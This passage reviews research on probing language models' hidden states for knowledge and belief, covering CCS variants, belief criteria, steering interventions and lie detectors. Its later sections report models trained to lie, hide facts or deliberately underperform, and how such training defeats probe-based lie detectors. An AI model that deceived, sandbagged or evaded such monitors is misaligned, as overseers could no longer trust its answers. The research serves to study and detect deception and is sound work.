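Ordinary normalisation removes one unwanted feature, the appended answer. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, extended it to other prominent features:

1. Average the two hidden states of each contrast pair.
2. Sort these averages into clusters. Laurito and colleagues used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.
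3. Within each cluster, normalise the "yes" texts and the "no" texts separately, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
4. Train CCS or contrastive PCA on the result.

The film reviews that end in "Banana" or "Shed" show how this works. Let $\ell$ be 1 if the appended label is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative", let $r$ be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let $y$ be 1 if the review really is positive and −1 if not. A simplified version of the derivation by Laurito and colleagues writes the hidden state as

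$$h = \ell u + r v + \ell y\, t + \ell r\, x + \ell r y\, z$$

The vector $u$ encodes the label and $v$ the random word. The vector $t$ encodes whether the label is correct, $x$ encodes the combination of label and random word, and $z$ encodes the combination of all three. The average of a pair is $rv$, so clustering the averages separates "Banana" from "Shed". Half the difference within a pair is

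$$u + y\,t + r\,x + r y\,z$$

Ordinary normalisation removes only $u$. If $x$ is longer than $t$, PCA finds the random word. Within the "Banana" cluster, $r$ is always 1, so $x$ is the same for every pair and subtracting the cluster's mean removes it. The same happens in the "Shed" cluster, which leaves $y(t + rz)$.

Laurito and colleagues tested the method mainly on Mistral-7B, with 50 probe fits per experiment. They trained on 70% of the data and tested on the remaining 30%. They applied only ordinary normalisation to the test data, because a probe should also work on questions outside the training clusters.

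| Accuracy (%) | PCA | PCA with clusters | CCS | CCS with clusters | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 51 | 81 | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 68 | 69 | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| True or false claims, plain prompt | 66 | 66 | 66 | 65 | 81 |
| The same, "literal" prompt | 79 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 81 |
| The same, "Professor Smith" prompt | 79 | 79 | 76 | 76 | 81 |

The method clearly helped against the random words. It also helped CCS against Alice's stated opinion, but hardly changed PCA. Results on five other models were mostly similar, except that clustering made the stated-opinion probes worse on Phi-2.

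The last three rows repeat the prompt experiment of Farquhar and colleagues on CommonClaim, a set of claims that includes many common misconceptions. Clustering made almost no difference here. Laurito and colleagues conclude that their method does not separate the model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates. However, the supervised probe scored 81% with all three prompts, so the correct answers were about equally readable each time. The longer prompts may have made those answers more prominent, which would explain some of the gap between prompts.

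Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the experiment in which Alice's anti-capitalist opinion is only implied. None of their CCS probes adopted her answers about companies, and PCA gave the correct topic every time, with ordinary normalisation. Mistral's own output did follow Alice, and its accuracy on companies fell from 96% to 39% when the worked examples included her mistakes. Here an unsupervised probe found the right answer where the output was usually wrong, which is what Burns and colleagues had wanted from CCS. Laurito and colleagues think the different result is most likely due to model size, since Mistral has 7 billion parameters and Chinchilla has 70 billion.

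### Which distractors survive clustering?

The term $rz$ in the derivation remains after cluster normalisation. A probe that used only $z$ would classify every "Banana" review correctly and every "Shed" review incorrectly. Its accuracy would be 50%, the same as that of a probe for the random word.

Clustering also works only if the distractor forms groups, and a property that varies continuously, such as text length, may not. If the distractor is correlated with the correct answer, removing it also removes some of the variance due to truth. Suppose 90% of the "Banana" reviews are positive and 90% of the "Shed" reviews are negative. Each cluster is then unbalanced, and by the formula for unbalanced answers, the variance due to truth falls to 36% of what it was.

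A deeper difficulty is that truth, like the distractors, combines the appended label with a property of the question. Both texts in a pair contain the same review, so the average of their hidden states may well encode whether the review is positive. If sentiment were the most prominent property of the averages, clustering would separate positive reviews from negative ones. Every text labelled "positive" in the positive group would be true, so subtracting the mean would delete truth. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the averages contain no information about the answer. They say this seems to hold in practice but may need more investigation.

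Ordinary CCS assumes that truth is the strongest contrast between the texts of a pair. Cluster normalisation instead assumes that the correct answer is inconspicuous in their average. A user without labels can't easily check either assumption. Reliance on the second may partly explain why Canavan and colleagues saw no appreciable gain from cluster normalisation on mathematics problems that included a professor's opinion. The opinion may also have changed the model's own judgement, which normalisation cannot undo.

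### Polarity-aware CCS

Polarity-aware CCS trains probes in the same way as ordinary CCS. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) measure how these probes respond when a statement is reversed. They use pairs of "safe" and "harmful" statements, such as "Men can show vulnerability and be respected" and "Men should not show vulnerability". They append "Yes" and "No" to each statement, so every pair yields four probabilities: $p_s^+$ and $p_s^-$ for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and $p_h^+$ and $p_h^-$ for the harmful one.

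A coherent probe should treat agreement with the safe statement like disagreement with the harmful one. The first measure, polar consistency, is the average squared departure from this rule, with a sign:

$$\mathrm{PC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_s^+ - p_h^-)^2 + (p_s^- - p_h^+)^2\right]\cdot \mathrm{sign}(p_s^+ - p_h^+)\cdot \mathrm{sign}(p_h^- - p_s^-)$$

It is negative if the probe sides with one statement when the text ends in "Yes" and with the other when it ends in "No". The second measure, the contradiction index, is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

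$$\mathrm{CI} = p_s^+\, p_h^+ + p_s^-\, p_h^-$$

The first three rows below are examples by Sadiekh and colleagues, and the last follows from the formulas.

| Probe's behaviour | $p_s^+$ | $p_s^-$ | $p_h^+$ | $p_h^-$ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Sides with the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
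| Contradicts itself | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Gives 0.5 to everything | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Polar consistency is ideally zero, but a probe that has learned nothing also scores zero, so the two measures have to be used together.

Sadiekh and colleagues applied them to 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters, including versions of BERT, DeBERTa, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. One dataset had 622 pairs, some negations and others independent formulations. Another had 625 pairs, all negations. A control version of the second dataset replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt".

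In models with at least 2 billion parameters, 28% of layers separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy, compared with only 1.6% in smaller models. Among the larger models, the choice between negated and reformulated pairs changed polar consistency by 0.030 on average and the contradiction index by 0.073, but replacing "not" with "ttt" changed them by 0.274 and 0.322. Instruction-tuned models had better and more stable values.

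The control shows that the probes respond to negation, which is useful to know after the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found. "Not" was about equally common in both groups, so the probes could not have separated them by its presence alone. But the separation is less sharp than the examples suggest. Where accuracy reached 75% in the larger models, the median contradiction index was 0.41. A perfectly symmetric probe would have an index of 0.41 if it gave about 0.71 to the texts on one side and 0.29 to those on the other.

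The labels also mark whether a statement is harmful, rather than whether it is true. A probe could score perfectly on both measures by tracking social acceptability, giving a high probability to agreement with acceptable statements and to disagreement with unacceptable ones. The measures can therefore reveal that a probe is incoherent, but not what a coherent probe is tracking.

### Adding paraphrases and labels

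A model that represents a statement as true should also represent its paraphrases as true. VINC-S, an extension of contrastive PCA by a team at EleutherAI and elsewhere, adds this requirement. The name stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision, the four terms of its objective.

For each question the team wrote several paraphrases of the "yes" text and the "no" text. Let $a_i$ and $c_i$ be the average scores that a direction $w$ gives to the two sets of paraphrases. VINC-S looks for the $w$ of length one that maximises

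$$\alpha\left[\mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(c)\right] - \beta V - 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,c) + \eta S$$

The variance and covariance (negation-consistency) terms come from contrastive PCA. $V$ is the average variance among paraphrases of the same text, so subtracting it favours directions along which scores vary little with wording. $S$ uses labelled examples and grows with the gap between the mean scores of true and false texts. The researcher chooses the four weights. Setting $\alpha = \gamma = 1$ and the others to zero gives contrastive PCA, and keeping only $S$ gives the difference of the class means. The best direction is again an eigenvector of a matrix.

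EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the quirky-models benchmark, which Mallen and Belrose introduced in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). The benchmark has 12 tasks, each with a model fine-tuned to answer truthfully when the name "Alice" appears in the text and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appears. The team trained probes on easier questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on harder questions in Bob's. To score well, a probe must keep finding the correct answer where the model has learned to give a wrong one.

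| Method | Transfer AUROC, averaged over all layers |
|---|---|
| VINC-S, best settings | 0.648 |
| Difference of means | 0.630 |
| Contrastive PCA | 0.611 |

The best settings beat the difference of means by less than two points, on a benchmark where guessing would score 0.5. They were found by searching over weights on that same benchmark, so even this gain may be overstated. The team concluded that the empirical side of the project was "largely unsuccessful" and gave no evidence that any of the methods generalised predictably better.

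Among the individual terms, variance mattered, which surprised the team because they had considered it unprincipled. Paraphrase invariance may have helped slightly. Negation consistency, the idea on which CCS is based, made the average over all layers worse. This conflicts with Schouten and Bloem, who found consistency essential when probing the full stop after a statement, and suggests that its value depends on the data and the layer.

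The benchmark is imperfect for this purpose because EleutherAI took the hidden states from the appended answer, whereas fine-tuning had trained the models to respond at the end of the question. Averaging over all layers also includes some that may contain little information about the answer. At the earliest layer that held most of that information, nearly all settings performed well, and similarly, as long as the variance term had its full weight.

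### Rankings

Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, extended CCS from yes-or-no questions to orderings, such as countries by size or reviews by sentiment. In their cheaper versions, the probe reads one hidden state per item and gives it a score $f$. One of their losses asks only that any two items $A$ and $B$ differ by at least a margin $m$:

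$$\min\left\{\max(0,\, f_A - f_B + m),\; \max(0,\, f_B - f_A + m)\right\}$$

On DeBERTa and GPT-2, their probes ranked items better than prompting did, and on the larger MPT-7B they did at least about as well. Like CCS, the method does not determine the direction, so the evaluation counted a ranking and its reverse as the same.

An ordering has more structure than a yes-or-no answer, because if A is above B and B is above C, A must be above C. But this rule doesn't help identify the right ordering, because any probe that gives each item a single number satisfies it, whatever the number measures. The loss above is zero for any ordering with large enough gaps, much as the CCS loss can be zero for any labelling. Stoehr and colleagues respond to the criticism about prominent features by saying they mainly want good predictions. That is a reasonable aim for a ranking tool, but it means giving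 up the claim that the probe reads what the model believes.

### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dropped the probe altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a set of labels that the model itself finds predictable. For a set $D$ of questions $x_i$ with proposed labels $y_i$, it maximises

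$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\}) - I(D)$$

To compute the first term, mutual predictability, the researcher shows the model all the questions other than $i$ with their proposed labels and records the probability it gives to the label of question $i$. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem that are both labelled "true". $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

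Trying every labelling is impossible, so the search proceeds in steps:

1. Give a few questions, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another question, or one that already has a label, and assign the label the model considers most probable given the rest.
3. Repair any contradictions this causes.
4. Keep the change if $U$ rises. If it falls, keep it with a probability that shrinks as the loss grows and as the search goes on.

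The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the finished labels and compared the result with CCS on three tasks: judging solutions to mathematics problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca).

| Accuracy (%) | CCS | Internal coherence maximisation | Fine-tuning on given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
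| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The given labels come from the benchmark itself for the first two tasks and from one human annotation per example for Alpaca. The comparison uses CCS's best layer and the better of its two signs, which favours CCS. But it also compares a linear probe on a fixed model with a fully fine-tuned model, so better labels are probably not the only reason for the gap.

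Mutual predictability improves on the CCS loss. The theorems of Farquhar and colleagues rely on every labelling being able to reach the same loss, which is not true of mutual predictability. If 2,560 labels follow no pattern, the model can do little better than give each a probability of one half, and the sum of the natural log probabilities is about −1,774. If it can predict each label with 95% confidence, the sum is about −131. Mutual predictability resembles the description length that Voita and Titov measured, since both give better scores to labels that take few bits to encode once the pattern is clear.

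The rule against contradictions contributed less. Without it, TruthfulQA results were only moderately worse, though on Alpaca the search nearly always ended with the same label on every example. Wen and colleagues credit their success mainly to mutual predictability, and say it addresses Farquhar and colleagues' criticism.

### Does higher accuracy mean access to beliefs?

One test by Wen and colleagues supports the idea that the labels from their search follow the model's own view. They added random errors to the correct labels until these were only as accurate as the search labels, which came from the model's own predictions. The model learned less well from the corrupted labels than from the search labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that the mistakes in the search labels agree with how the model understands the task.

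In another test, the task was to guess which of two blog posts a man wrote. The method reached about 80% accuracy, the same as training on the true answers, while human annotators reached 60%. This matters because CCS was originally meant to answer questions people can't.

Accuracy on the three main tasks is weaker evidence about beliefs. The correct answer on Alpaca is the majority vote of four people, so a method that tracked human opinion perfectly would score 100%. On TruthfulQA and GSM8K, the correct answer is also what a well-informed person would say.

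The method also relies on the model's output probabilities, whereas CCS was supposed to work when the output could not be trusted. If a model's false answers followed a consistent rule, they might be just as mutually predictable as true ones. This could easily happen, since Laurito and colleagues found that a few worked examples with Alice's mistakes were enough to make most of Mistral's answers about companies wrong. A labelling that followed Alice's pattern of mistakes would probably score well.

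The method also still depends on a feature's prominence. Wen and colleagues constructed pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to judge which was better. The method did no better than guessing. Yet a model that had seen enough labelled pairs could presumably work out the rule, which would make that labelling highly predictable as well. If so, the objective allowed that labelling, but the search did not find it because it started from the model's usual idea of a good poem. CCS also combines a permissive objective with a search that favours prominent features.

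### Would a simulated character pass every test?

All the added rules compare answers with one another, so a character with coherent opinions will satisfy them as well as the model's own beliefs do. The anti-capitalist Alice denies that a text is about a company, accepts the negation of that claim, and gives the same answer if the question is reworded. Further logical constraints wouldn't rule out her answers either, provided she draws the right conclusions from her false premises. Giving a rule more weight in the loss cannot favour the model's answers over hers if both satisfy the rule.

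Adding rules can still exclude some rivals. Suppose one person believes both A and B, a second believes only A, and a third believes only B. Two of the three believe A and two believe B, but only one believes "A and B". A probe that reported majority opinion would therefore break the rule for conjunctions, even though it passes the test for negation. Requiring paraphrase invariance excludes features of wording. Coherent points of view remain, such as that of a single expert, or of an agent that is just like the model except that the agent is mistaken about one subject.

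A natural reply is that a model represents only a few truth-like features, as Burns hypothesises. A researcher could then train a probe for each and compare them. The failed replication on Mistral gives this some support, since Alice's view never became a candidate there. But if Laurito and colleagues are right that model size explains why Mistral's results differed from Chinchilla's, larger models will represent more characters clearly enough for their views to become candidates. Two models in slightly different set-ups are not enough to establish such a trend.

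A short list of candidates also helps only if something distinguishes them. The quirky-models benchmark is close to ideal for this, because it has two known points of view and labels from contexts where the model is truthful. Probes transferred well from Alice's contexts to Bob's at some layers, but EleutherAI could choose and score those layers because it had the correct answers. When nobody can check the answers, candidates that agree on everything people know would be as hard to tell apart on a short list as on a long one.

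## What would show that a probe reads a belief?

Consistency tests can't separate a model's beliefs from the views of a coherent character, so evidence about belief has to come from elsewhere. A probe that answers most questions correctly could be reading at least four things: whether a text is true, whether the model takes it to be true, what the model is about to say, or what a person described in the text thinks. These four usually agree on ordinary questions, so telling them apart requires data on which they differ.

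| Pair | Data on which the two differ |
|---|---|
| Truth and the model's belief | Questions on which the model is mistaken, such as who holds an office that changed hands after its training data ended |
| Truth and what the model is about to say | Prompts that make a false answer likely, such as worked examples full of mistakes |
| Truth and a person's opinion | Texts about a character with a false opinion, like the anti-capitalist Alice |
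| The model's belief and what it is about to say | Instructions to lie about something the model knows |
| The model's belief and a person's opinion | A story in which Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and Ben moves them to a shelf while she is out |
| What the model is about to say and a person's opinion | A text that gives Anna's opinion of a film and then asks for Ben's |

Researchers can label three of the four without examining the model's internals. They can look up the truth, run the model to see its output, and find the person's opinion in the text. They can't label belief this way, so each of the three rows that involve it depends on an assumption about what the model believes.

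The rows without belief are easier to test. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) measured the correlation between whether a statement is true and the probability a model assigns to its text. On LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation was 0.85 for plain statements about the locations of cities. It was −0.63 for negated statements, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. A probe for probable text would therefore look like a truth probe on the plain statements but fail on the negated ones.

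### Four criteria

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for calling something in a model's hidden states a belief. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | Does CCS test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The answers are mostly correct on questions where the model should have true beliefs | Not in training, though researchers measure it afterwards with labels |
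| Coherence | The answers obey logic and probability, extend to combinations such as "A and B", and don't change with rewording | Only for opposite answers to the same question |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the hidden states works across subjects | Not in training, though transfer tests check it in part |
| Use | The model relies on the representation, as it would on a belief, to decide what to output | No |

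CCS thus trains on part of one criterion, coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein repeat their 2023 argument that even full coherence would not be enough by itself to show that a probe reads a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein say a model encodes truth in two ways if it stores truth along the same line for two subjects but in opposite directions. The 2022 transfer results could not reveal such a reversal, so Roger's single probe for all datasets is the better test of uniformity.

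### Objections to the criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein require a model's beliefs to be accurate, but only on settled questions, so a model can be wrong about monetary policy without failing. Accuracy still seems the wrong requirement, since a believer can be badly mistaken. A model trained on false documents might draw sensible conclusions from them and fail. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reasonable beliefs would be a more appealing standard philosophically, but they choose accuracy because it is much easier to check and because true beliefs would help to explain why a model performs well.

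A different objection to uniformity is that it partly reflects what is convenient for researchers. A model might track truth piecemeal, with one mechanism for cities and another for arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein would grant that such a model has beliefs in some sense, but not a single representation of them. There is some evidence of piecemeal tracking. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions, while in the 70-billion-parameter model both separated along the same direction.

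Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that a belief needs an internal representation. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another's attack, without an internal representation of a discovered attack, because it can find each one through a new search. If beliefs in language models were like this, a probe might find nothing even in a model whose behaviour was easy to predict from its beliefs.

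Herrmann and Levinstein agree that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations. They look for representations in language models anyway, because the usual behavioural methods work badly there. Economists can learn what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect winnings, and they may not motivate it. We can, however, inspect all of its hidden states. That is a good reason to look inside, but since belief may not require internal representations, failing to find one is weak evidence that the model has no beliefs.

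The criteria may also be too permissive. A model that learned from human writing could represent what a well-informed author would assert. This representation could be accurate, coherent and uniform, and using it would help the model predict text. The four criteria would therefore not distinguish it from the model's own belief.

### How an intervention can test use

To test whether a model uses the representation a probe finds, researchers change the hidden states and check whether the output changes as it would if the model's belief had changed. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. A researcher moves the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" along the supposed truth direction, towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the direction probably affects its reasoning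 as well as its answers about what is true.

The difficulty is that the effect of a belief depends on what else the model is doing. An honest model and a deceptive one both need accurate beliefs but use them differently. This difference could help to separate belief from planned output. Suppose a model knows that a key is in the left drawer, and answers "left" when told to be honest and "right" when told to lie. If an intervention makes it believe that the key is in the right drawer, the honest answer should become "right" and the lie should become "left". An intervention on what the model is about to say would instead produce "right" both times. (This test follows from their argument and is not an experiment they report.)

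Without such a contrast, an intervention can succeed even when the probe reads something other than a belief. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer before the model had written any reasoning. It reports that moving the hidden states along the probes' directions changed the final answer more often than moving them along perpendicular directions. The probes had found something the models used, but it may have been an answer they had already chosen.

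### Separating and moving: an example with two numbers

A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because the best direction for detecting a property can be a poor one for changing it. An invented example with two-entry hidden states shows why:

$$h = 2t\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + f\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

Here $t$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $f$ is an unrelated feature, such as whether the style is formal, that is 1 as often as it is −1. True statements have the hidden states (3, 1) and (1, −1), and false ones have (−1, 1) and (−3, −1).

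The means of the two classes are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so the difference between them lies along the first entry. A better probe subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels $f$ and gives exactly 2 for every true statement and −2 for every false one. The first entry alone gives 3, 1, −1 and −3. These values have the right signs, but two of the four states are closer to the boundary, so a little noise causes more mistakes.

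Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use the general formula for this kind of probe:

$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

The vectors $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the class means, and the matrix $\Sigma_W$ describes how much the hidden states vary within each class. Multiplying by the inverse of $\Sigma_W$ turns the probe away from directions with large irrelevant variation. In the example, with very small independent noise in each entry, the formula gives almost exactly the direction (1, −1).

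Suppose the model's later layers output "true" whenever the first entry is positive. A researcher takes the false statement whose hidden state is (−3, −1) and moves that state a distance of 4.

| Hidden state | First entry | Second entry | Probe's score | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | −3 | −1 | −2 | False |
| Moved along the difference of the means | 1 | −1 | 2 | True |
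| Moved along the probe's direction | −0.17 | −3.83 | 3.66 | False |

Moving a false statement's hidden state along the difference of the means produces the hidden state of a real true statement with the same style. If it is moved along the probe's direction instead, the result is unlike any state in the data, and the model still answers "false" even though the probe scores it higher than any true statement.

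The result depends on what we assume about the later layers. If those layers also subtracted the second entry from the first, the probe's direction would be more efficient. Only an experiment on the model can show which direction works better.

### What interventions on truth directions found

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) included CCS in such an experiment. The researchers shifted the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens, while LLaMA-7B answered questions from TruthfulQA. The score was the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so the model couldn't do well by always replying "I have no comment".

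| Direction of the shift | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| No shift | 30.5 |
| Random | 31.2 |
| CCS | 33.4 |
| Weights of a supervised probe | 34.8 |
| Difference of the class means | 42.3 |

When used to shift the model's answers, the CCS direction did only 2.2 points better than a random direction, which is weak evidence that the model uses what CCS found. But the supervised probe's weights did almost as badly, even though a supervised probe on the best single head was 83.3% accurate. CCS may therefore have found a direction that separates answers reasonably well but is poor at changing them.

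The comparison was also uneven, because Li and colleagues tuned the strength of the shift separately for each direction, and the difference of the means changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text several times as much as CCS did. Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by setting the strengths so that each direction had the same effect on neutral sentences. They tested a range of directions between the covariance-adjusted probe and the difference of the means, in three newer models. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering worked better along directions closer to the difference of the means in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

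To find where to intervene, Marks and Tegmark first gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true or false. They then replaced its hidden states one at a time with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Replacing the states over the statement's last word and full stop strongly affected the answer. Shifting hidden states like these along a truth direction could make the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The difference between the mean hidden states for true and false statements had more effect than the directions found by logistic regression or CCS, though all three were about equally accurate as probes. These results are good evidence that the model uses the direction when asked whether a statement is true, but weaker evidence that it relies on the direction in other decisions.

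The pattern may not extend to every behaviour. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found that on Llama-3.1-8B, logistic regression detected deception better, while the difference of the means steered it better. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), the difference of the means detected it better and logistic regression steered it better. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that none of seven ways of turning a probe for correct answers into an intervention consistently improved success on new questions, though the tests were small.

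### Innocent reasons for disagreement

When a probe is right and the model's output is wrong, the model is not necessarily hiding an answer it knows. Li and colleagues found a 40-point gap on TruthfulQA between the accuracy of probes and that of LLaMA-7B's own answers. But the probes classified answers they were given, while the model had to generate its own, and the probes were trained on labelled answers.

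Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked at how confident each side was when they disagreed. They distinguished three cases:

- In confabulation, the model confidently gives a wrong answer and the probe is unsure.
- In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the output on others.
- In "deception", the probe is confidently right and the output confidently wrong. They keep the quotation marks because this pattern is necessary for a lie but doesn't establish one.

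They trained supervised linear probes on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and factual claims (CREAK). They also tried a weighted average of the two probabilities. These are the results for GPT-J:

| Accuracy (%) | Output | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

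Most disagreements between the probes and the model's output were confabulation or heterogeneity. On SciQ, averaging the probe and the output did better than using either alone, so the output must have been right on some questions the probe got wrong. The probes' main advantage was better calibration, meaning their confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

Only CREAK had many cases of apparent deception. The model's output was close to guessing on CREAK, and Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt would probably change the result, so the model may not have understood the question. These models are small and old, so the proportions may not hold for current ones, but the three categories still apply. A CCS probe that beats the output may likewise be better calibrated, or more accurate on a different set of questions.

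### Why is it hard to find a known lie?

The most direct test would use a model that says one thing and verifiably believes another. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need.

Some apparent deception may be only a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without any view about what they think. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers after a trigger phrase may not represent those answers as false.

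Role-play makes the labels uncertain too. One prompt in MASK, a test of honesty in language models, casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The model may have treated its reply as fiction, and it isn't clear whether a good lie detector should respond to fiction.

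Prompts can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to stop claiming this under normal circumstances. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, which would make its claim to be Qwen sincere. A researcher who assumed that Gemini still believed it was Gemini would label an honest answer as a lie.

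Fine-tuning a model on documents that assert a false fact might give it a known belief. But this sometimes fails, especially for implausible facts, and checking whether the model believes the fact raises the same questions as checking any other belief.

### Models trained to lie

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to meet this standard. They reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and for most found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 models of their own from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some of these know the user's gender and deny it, and others deliberately do badly at mathematics.

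There are two pieces of evidence that the models believe what they deny. First, they state the hidden fact in the reasoning they write before answering, then deny it in the answer. Second, Cooney and colleagues gave them new tasks where the fact was useful but not asked about. In the models with a secret about gender, the secret affected answers on 60% to 78% of these prompts. The second check matters because training had also shaped the written reasoning, which could have become a habit like the denials.

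They tested four lie detectors. Two were probes on hidden states, one used the probabilities of the model's answers to unrelated questions, and one was another language model that read the written reasoning. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, is 0.5 for guessing. When ordinary models lied because a prompt led them to, the medians for the first three detectors were between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained models they fell sharply:

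| Detector | Median balanced accuracy on models trained to lie |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructed honesty and deception | 0.52 |
| Probe trained on answers to "did you lie?" | 0.65 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.50 |
| Reader of the written reasoning | 0.82 |

The last detector had a large advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had used the written reasoning to verify the beliefs. Training was not the only cause of the drop, since the first and third detectors also failed when a prompt made a model hide what it knew about gender. The "did you lie?" probe worked well in that case and failed only after training, so its result is the clearest evidence that training a model to lie can defeat a probe.

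Both probes were supervised, so the study is only indirect evidence about CCS. They were trained on labelled examples of one kind of lie and then tested on another. A probe trained without labels might avoid this problem, but it would still have to find the belief in the same hidden states, and these results give no reason to think that the belief would be the most prominent contrast there.

Any such test also has to use lies that some method already exposes, because researchers cannot prove that a model is lying without first detecting what it believes. Success on those lies would be weak evidence that a probe could detect better-hidden ones.

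### Deception without a false statement

Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception, because people can mislead by saying true things. In a well-known perjury case, an examiner asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered that his company had once had one, which was true, but he had also had a personal account. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) reports a test of whether supervised truth probes detect this kind of answer. Berger wrote an honest answer, a lie and a misleading but not false answer to each of 97 questions. The misleading answer to a question about what hippos eat, for example, was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey.

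| Share that the probe classified as false (%) | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 53.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.4 | 56.7 | 27.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83.5 | 47.4 | 17.5 |

Berger concludes that lie detectors have a serious blind spot. But if these probes read only truth, they should have classified misleading answers as false about as rarely as honest ones. The middle column shows that they classified misleading answers as false about twice as often as honest ones, or more. They may have partly picked up whether an answer was misleading, irrelevant or unusual.

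When Berger trained the probes on statements within short dialogues, they classified more of the misleading answers as false (between 64% and 82%) and fewer of the honest ones (between 5% and 19%). This made them more useful for detecting deception, but apparently less specific to truth. He suggests combining a probe for what the model represents as true with one for what it represents the listener as believing, so that a detector could flag answers likely to leave the listener with a false belief. The detector would have to distinguish the model's belief from the listener's, and he cautions that it isn't yet clear whether either representation plays the causal role of a belief.
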